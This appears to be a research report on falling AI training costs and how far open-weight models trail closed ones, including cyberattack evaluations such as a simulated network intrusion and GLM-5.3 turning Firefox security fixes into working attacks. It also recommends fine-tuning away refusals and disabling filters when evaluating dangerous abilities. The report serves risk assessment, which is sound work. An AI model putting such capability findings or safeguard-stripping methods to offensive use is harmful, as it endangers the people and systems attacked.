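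All these rates are far below what the cost identity suggests. If hardware improves by 49% a year and software tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, costs should fall 15-fold a year. GPT-2 is so small that rebuilding it misses the software gains that appear only in larger runs. V3 beat GPT-4's scores, so a model that only matched them would have cost less.

### One graphics card

Nobody has to pay these sums to get GPT-4's abilities in 2026, because better models are free to download and many run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the world's best model from 6 to 12 months earlier.

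The lag was six or seven months on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index, but twelve on LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LMArena fits that warning, so twelve months is probably closer to the real lag in everyday use.

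Evidence from 2026 is thinner and comes mostly from enthusiasts. In a talk at an AI Engineer conference, a speaker said that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running on his RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, was better than Llama 3 405B from about a year and a half earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, while Llama needs about 200. The speaker added that benchmark scores are an incomplete measure, because until the summer of 2025 no model he could run locally worked properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

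Ahmad Osman forecast at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026. He called this conservative. It would still put the card 18 months behind an open-weight model that itself trailed the best closed ones, a longer lag than Epoch AI measured in 2025. The two estimates may differ because Osman was considering demanding work such as programming, where small models fall furthest behind. Together, they reasonably suggest a lag of about a year on test scores and up to two years on long practical tasks.

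The card can run such a model but could not have trained it. Training 27 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A gaming card that managed 10^14 useful FLOP per second would need about 500 years, and renting a cluster to do it would cost about $2.3 million. Owners of gaming cards therefore depend on companies to pay for the training and release the weights for free. If those companies stopped releasing weights, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would start to grow.

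### What the rebuilds imply for today's frontier models

Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, costs about $140 million at the illustrative rent. If the cost of matching such a model falls 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, it will reach $1 million in a little over five years. At the 4.6-fold annual rate between GPT-4 and V3, that would take just over three years. Costs have fallen at similar rates outside language models too. Heim and Pilz describe an image classifier whose training cost fell nearly fourfold a year.

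When a new ability comes mainly from further training on top of a base model, a company that already has a strong base model and a few thousand chips can copy it quickly. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the o1 preview, and the additional training run was cheap. Everyone else has to train or download a base model first, or download R1 itself, which has been available since its release.

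The rebuilds of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are less informative about current models because they concern pre-training, for which the recipes, the training text and much of the code are public. The 2.5-fold rate therefore does not show how quickly the reinforcement learning used to train today's models gets cheaper to copy.

These rebuilds all match an original on exam questions, sentence completion or prediction of web text, but dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network, involve long chains of actions. Osman's fellow speaker found that local models were good at exams well before they were useful in a programming agent. Rebuilds that equal GPT-6 Astra on a standard index may still be weaker attackers, perhaps for another year or more. A price based on benchmark scores therefore gives an early estimate of when a small actor could have the dangerous ability.

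## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as a frontier model, others don't need to train their own to get the same capabilities. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between three and eight months, depending on the tasks and how the evaluator defines catching up.

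Some evaluators also report the score gap, the difference between the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on a given date. It shows how much better the closed model is, but not how long users of open models must wait for the same ability.

### From many benchmarks to one score

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, got 90% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, got 96%. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks into one score.

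CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the recorded results. Because it estimates difficulty separately from ability, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

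CAISI scores models on five equally weighted fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds and should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, an evaluator finds an earlier closed model that scored about the same as the open-weight model and compares their release dates.

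### Epoch AI's general index

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to measure how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch reported as "around 3". The average gap in ECI score was 7 points (interval 0 to 14), about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

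Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found a lag of 4 months and a score gap of 8 points (7 to 11). For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly ahead of it. To allow for noise, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to 6 months when Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher outright.

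Under the stricter count, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, which is above the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on 18 November 2025. The lag grows daily until a stronger open-weight model appears, so an average over several months is higher than the figure on a release day.

Epoch's data also show that the followers used little compute. Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, its final run would cost about $8 million. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $92 million at the same rate, but it labels the compute estimate speculative.

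Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. An open-weight model that is four months behind the best public model can be further behind the best model a company uses internally.

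### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but the Chinese models it tests are mostly open-weight, so its results also serve as estimates of the lag. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only about 2 months.

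CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model on its own servers, and included two tests whose questions are not public. On one of those tests, a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. But on the three public mathematics contests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

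In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI rated it close to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and close to Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.8's 61%, although Zhipu had claimed that its coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

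Only some fields therefore contributed to the improvement from eight months to six. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real, because the two assessments used slightly different sets of benchmarks. The direction of the gap, at least, has been constant. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones. In November 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but said it still trailed the leading American models.

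### Cyber tests

The lag matters most for dangerous abilities, and evaluators have measured it most carefully for cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

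AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for technical people with little cyber experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts that gap at 4.3 months. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

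The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro fell short of the weaker Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got stuck. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks.

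Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. The table gives AISI's estimates of the cost per task, based on the developers' advertised prices and only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it is compared with | Cost of a 100-million-token network run | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $46 against about $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
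| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against about $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns against assuming that open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the later jumps in cyber ability by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026.

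Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, gave some early evidence on that question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can take over a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it a way in.

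The evaluators also gave K3 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks on them. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The evaluators did not estimate a lag in months, and K3's overall cyber score is based on this benchmark alone.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the newest figure, using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, led the open-weight models and matched the closed frontier's score from 6 to 7 months earlier. According to the website 4o4-ai, an earlier study that measured task difficulty by how long human experts take put GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind. The studies used different tasks, so their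 agreement on roughly half a year is better evidence than any one alone.

A model half a year behind can still do damage. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

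### How the lag has changed since 2023

The lag was longest at the start of the period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the first open-weight model to match it, about 14 months later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, closed the gap on Epoch's index until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

DeepSeek-R1 nearly closed the gap again in January 2025, less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1. R1 attracted far more attention than Llama had, but on Epoch's index the gap was smallest in the summer of 2024.

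| Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 matches GPT-4, Epoch AI | about 14 months |
| July to September 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Epoch AI | none |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and o1, DeepSeek's tests | 1.5 months after the full o1, 4 after its preview |
| January to September 2025 | Cyber tests, AISI | 6–10 months |
| January to May 2026 | General index, Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
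| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields, CAISI | 6 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tests, AISI | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index, Barry | 6–7 months |

The general lag probably widened after early 2025, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. The increase in Epoch's estimate from 3.5 to 4 months is well within the margin of error, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two studies. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank over roughly the same period.

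The data for recent months also tend to change. In October 2025 the best open-weight model in Epoch's data, an updated R1, trailed GPT-5 by about 10 points. Epoch warned that this probably overstated the gap, because it had too few results for newer open models. The 2026 data include Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025, which trails GPT-5 by about 4 points. The 8-point average of early 2026 does look like a widening compared with that 4-point gap.

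Estimates from the autumn of 2026 range from three to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a September report by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Tom's Hardware later gave Mozilla's range as three to six months. In late November it suggested that the lag could grow to as much as nine, a projection based on reports of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. Nobody had measured a nine-month lag by then.

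The same article gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, so this 18-point gap is weak evidence of whether the lag has grown or shrunk since the summer.

Two other late estimates are below nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* places Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American developers. This doubling is in line with Realtid's estimate, although ChinaTalk counts every benefit of following, including distillation.

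### Who publishes the weights

Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, made the strongest open-weight models of 2026. American developers also publish weights, but usually for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index in August 2025, about 9 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week and kept closed. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has only 31 billion parameters.

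Because so few developers are near the front, one company's decision can change the lag by months. Meta published the leading open-weight model of 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, just below the level that closed models had passed on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have been about two months on the day of release. The best open-weight model available that day was GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9, slightly below what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier.

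Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of the larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API. This had little effect on the lag in the spring of 2026, because Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below Kimi K2.6. If the other Chinese leaders also held back their best models, open-weight users would have to wait longer even if Chinese developers kept pace with American ones.

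A developer can also release the service first and the weights later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after its launch. By then K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. This short delay gives outside evaluators some time to test a model before its release becomes irreversible. AISI and CAISI published their K3 results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights.

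According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published K3's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. Some companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but people who run it for themselves do not.

K3 is far too large for a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, as much memory as 58 RTX 3090 gaming cards combined. A small actor would have to rent several servers to run it privately, or use a hosting company that could cut off its access.

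## Why measurements of the gap disagree

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka put the model 64 days behind the closed frontier, meaning that a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Three weeks after the release, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both figures can be true because the nine months are a projection of how large the lag could become.

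Measurements of a single model can differ nearly as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same look-back method as Raschka, with the June version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. CAISI put it about eight months behind. For Kimi K3, Raschka gets 95 days, while the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and considered four the minimum.

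### Four answers from one timeline

Some reports measure the gap as a difference in scores, while readers expect a length of time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk from 9% in May to 3%. The 3% comes from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. It doesn't show how long developers would need to gain those last points, which might be a few weeks or most of a year.

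Converting a gap in points to months requires a rate of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose from GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI found in early 2026 would be about seven months. Epoch AI itself measured four months, or six on its stricter test. The conversion is rough because the best closed score rises in jumps when new models are released.

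Unlike a lag, a gap in points can still indicate how much longer the tasks are that the leading model can handle. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

The measured lag also depends on which dates the evaluator subtracts. In an invented example, closed models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on the dates below, and an open-weight model later comes within a point of each score.

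| Closed model's score | Closed release | Comparable open-weight release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| 110 | 1 April | 1 August | 4 months |
| 120 | 1 July | 1 February, next year | 7 months |
| 130 | 1 October | 1 August, next year | 10 months |

On 1 October, the best open-weight model is the one released in August, which scores 109. It was four months behind at release and is now six months behind, because the closed model it roughly matches is six months old. An evaluator who treats 109 and 110 as a tie counts only from 1 July, when a clearly better closed model appeared, and reports three months. The last row shows that an open-weight model will take ten months to match today's best closed model, though nobody can know that until the following August.

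Raschka reports two of these quantities. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag runs from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched, to the day Moonshot published the weights. Measured to 3 December, the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. It will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if nobody releases a stronger open-weight model by then. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, so later open-weight releases alone could account for part of the forecast nine-month gap.

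Release-day figures give the lag at its smallest, because it grows until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K3's lag was 95 days on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights were released 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, its lag had grown to 195 days by then and averaged 145. The average lag is the release-day lag plus half the time until the next record-setting open-weight release. Epoch AI's figure is this kind of average.

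Measuring the gap forward from a closed model and back from an open one also gives different results for real models. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the first open-weight model in Epoch AI's table to score higher was Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, so GPT-5's users had an advantage for 8.4 months. But K2.6 was only five months behind closed models on its release day.

Answers to the forward-looking question can be too low when the data is incomplete. In the invented example, an analyst working on 1 October has complete data only for the first two rows, which average 3.5 months, while all four rows average six. The levels that open-weight models take longest to reach are missing because no open-weight model has reached them yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. An analyst can avoid it by counting only backwards from the open-weight model, but the result then describes how old the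 matched closed models are and leaves out the level of today's best ones. yaroslavvb gives the same caution. GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

Statistical noise also widens the disagreement. Epoch AI's central estimate for Kimi K2.6 is 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below GPT-5's score, and the high end is above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which came out the same week. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch counts near-ties as no lag. That choice probably explains much of why Epoch found Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model while Raschka found it 71 days behind. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which has a similar score, 71 days before Llama.

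Comparing opposite ends of two ranges can also exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes a technology executive who concluded from AISI's cyber tests that the gap had shrunk from ten months to four and would soon vanish. He had taken the longest lag from the older range of 6 to 10 months and the shortest from the newer range of 4 to 7. The midpoint fell by about a third, from 8 months to 5.5.

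### Seventeen benchmarks and a private–public split

In the widest comparison so far, the team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, collected about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks in 2026. Eight of the 17 were private, meaning that model developers cannot read the questions. Open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. On both, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

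The group set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months on each. Raschka's 130 days for R1 is the same interval. The group dates each gap to the open-weight release so that thresholds no open-weight model has matched yet do not distort the estimate of the current gap.

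This method tends to produce longer lags than a release-day count, even when the scores are identical. A strong open-weight model may pass several thresholds at once, including old ones that no open-weight model had passed before, and each one counts as a separate data point. In the case of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6, a threshold at 150 on Epoch AI's scale would record the full 8.4 months, and one at 151 would record five. One of the group's data points for Kimi K2.5 is a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, although K2.5 was never that far behind overall. The group defends counting it because a ten-month gap did exist until K2.5 closed it.

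Few benchmarks test every important model, so for each threshold the group judged whether an untested model would probably have crossed it earlier, and rejected the data point if so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some, always to include more data. They also rejected duplicates, where the same two models were compared at several thresholds of one benchmark.

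Their own audit of the scores, which Claude wrote and they edited lightly, found that a single independent evaluator had run all the models under comparable settings for only six of the 17 benchmarks. For four, the scores came largely from the developers or other people who submitted results, and the remaining seven were in between. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 is of the weaker sort.

Several of the caveats suggest that the gap is shorter than 8 to 10 months. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and evaluators have to send ARC-AGI questions through the developers' APIs. Both could raise closed models' scores. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model will cross a threshold early by luck. However, the group suspects that open-weight models trail by more on real work than on any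 benchmark, though it calls this speculation.

The private–public split is fairly convincing, since two non-overlapping sets of benchmarks show the same trend at different levels, but its cause is less certain. Training to the test is the obvious explanation, but private benchmarks also differ from public ones in other ways. For instance, all three benchmarks that the group classed as reasoning tests are private, so an unusual kind of question could produce part of the split.

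### Training to the test

Developers can raise public benchmark scores by training on leaked questions or on tasks that resemble the test. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear always close behind the best closed models. But he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their standing to overfitting alone. Closed models' scores can be inflated too. Lambert cites Gemini 3, which had excellent results but hardly any role in the programming agents people were using.

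Lambert also argues, more broadly, that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides what the models can do. The leading benchmarks change subject every 12 to 18 months. They went from chat and simple mathematics to coding and tool use, and the closed developers are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare. Followers can keep up as long as somebody can build a training environment that mirrors the tests in a popular index. The newer fields are harder to test and their data is less public, so he expects open-weight models to struggle there, but he admits the evidence is very limited.

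If he is right, the measured lag depends on how old the tests are. The first tests in a new subject will show a larger gap than tests in an established one, which followers have had time to train for. SemiAnalysis deals with this by choosing separate benchmarks and leading models for each era, though it concedes that picking the best open model and the best closed model is subjective. It kept Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, despite its many known faults because no close substitute represented its era.

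Who picks the tests can also affect the result. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI, a US government body, probably also has a political agenda. CAISI's results show the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer described Mozilla's own report, which found a lag of about four months, as partly advocacy for open models.

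### How the test is run

Anybody with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and some hosts run it badly. Evaluators with private questions avoid the developer's own service, which might store the questions, and use a hosting company that promises to keep no data. A small fault in that company's set-up can lower scores without anyone noticing. The WeirdML group, METR and Epoch AI all use such hosts for private tests, so poor hosting could account for some of the extra lag on private benchmarks, though how much is unknown. Artificial Analysis now publishes an index of how accurately different hosts run the same model, which suggests that the differences are large enough to matter.

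Scores also depend on the test software, which feeds tasks to the model and gives it tools. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI measured 79% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Opus 4.6, while the benchmark's organisers measured about 85% and 69%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 46% comes from CAISI, so comparing it with the organisers' scores for closed models would wrongly add about six points to the gap. The WeirdML group left out CAISI's results for this reason. The effect is sometimes small. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's table and 67.2% in an independent run, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

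Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. thezvi observes that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at the highest effort setting, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. This makes the model look closer to the frontier than it feels in ordinary use. But an attacker with a valuable target can also choose the highest setting, so the score at that setting may be the relevant one for misuse.

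Too little effort has the opposite effect, as AISI warned about its own cyber tests. People who hold the weights can also keep fine-tuning a model long after an evaluator has finished. Closed models also lose points when their developers' filters block a test question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls this effect immaterial for its index, but the effect could easily be larger on a test of hacking or biology.

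Grading adds further uncertainty. The largest knowledge-work test in the Artificial Analysis index counts for 15% of the score, and AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade it. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to prevent bias towards any grader's related models, but every grader is a closed American model. If they all give higher scores to a certain style of work, closed models benefit, and models distilled from them may too.

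The lag also depends on which open-weight model counts as available. Mozilla compared models that companies host. In its hardware chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 52.6, which is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 40, which is 23 points below. For someone who cannot rent a cluster or will not use a hosting company, the relevant lag is longer than the headline figure.

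### Revisions of the index

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, mostly towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. These changes moved the score gap a great deal. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the October figures from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the others from yaroslavvb and Tom's Hardware.

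| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 June | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 (weights not yet public) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 27 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 8 points in five weeks even though the model had not changed. The rest of the gap's increase from 3 to 18 points came from a new closed model and from new tests that suited closed models better, including one that penalises a model for inventing facts. A reader would conclude from the June and October headlines that China had nearly caught up, and from the October and November headlines that it had fallen far behind.

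The revision also affects the lag. On the October version, the first closed model to reach Kimi's 55 was apparently Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September, 43 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Raschka's 64 days come from a different scale, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis designed it to put models released years apart on one scale, using item response theory, the method CAISI uses. The blogger datamager instead replayed four eras of the older index on a fixed scale. On that reconstruction, open-weight models reached GPT-5's level about five months after its release, compared with more than eight on Epoch AI's index. A consistent scale removes the jumps caused by revisions, but it cannot correct for tests that were too easy or too public.

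### Models that exist before anyone can use them

Every lag in this section is measured from the day a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model to score higher in Epoch AI's table was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The lag was 9.4 months from o3's release and 13.2 months from its announcement, though OpenAI may have changed the model between the two dates.

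Open models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API 12 days before it published the weights, so a count that stops at the API launch gives 52 days instead of 64. Chinese developers also have unreleased models. Public dates therefore reveal little about how far one country's laboratories trail another's, though they do show when a downloadable copy becomes available.

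### What a measurement of risk would need

An evaluator who wants to estimate when a dangerous ability will be available in a downloadable model should test that ability directly, because general scores can hide large differences between fields. Raschka shows that Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall on the current Intelligence Index, with 41 for knowledge work and only 13 for science. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in mathematics, as it did in AISI's cyber test. Direct tests of cyberattack ability should include complete operations against defended networks as well as exam-style puzzles. Direct tests in biology should measure what a person could actually do with the model's help.

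The tasks should be private, which is harder to arrange for closed models than for open ones. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sharing the tasks, which also removes doubt about faulty hosting. To test a closed model, the evaluator must send the tasks through the developer's service, so it needs a binding promise that the developer will not store them or train on them.

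Evaluators should then make a serious attempt to get the best performance from both models. For the open-weight model, that includes fine-tuning to remove refusals and add skills, because its users will do the same. The closed model should run without its filters, since the aim is to find out when the ability first existed. Both models should get the same budget in dollars, because equal token limits understate what a cheap model can do.

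Finally, the evaluator needs two dates for the closed model: the day its developer first had a version with the ability, and the day the public could use it. The time from the first date to an open-weight match is the longest anyone could have had to prepare, but only the developer and those it warns can start preparing before the public release. Only the developer can determine the first date, and it would have to test for the ability during training to do so.

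## Whether the leaders stay ahead as costs fall

Falling costs help the leading developers as well as their followers. A method that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest company train a better one this year. Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks depends on how fast each side's spending grows and how much an already good model improves with more compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

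When chips or methods improve, reaching a given capability level takes less money, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvement lets every actor, including the richest, reach a higher level with the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability, "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has reached levels of ability that the other two cannot. The researchers conclude that large investors will usually be the first to encounter new abilities, including dangerous ones.

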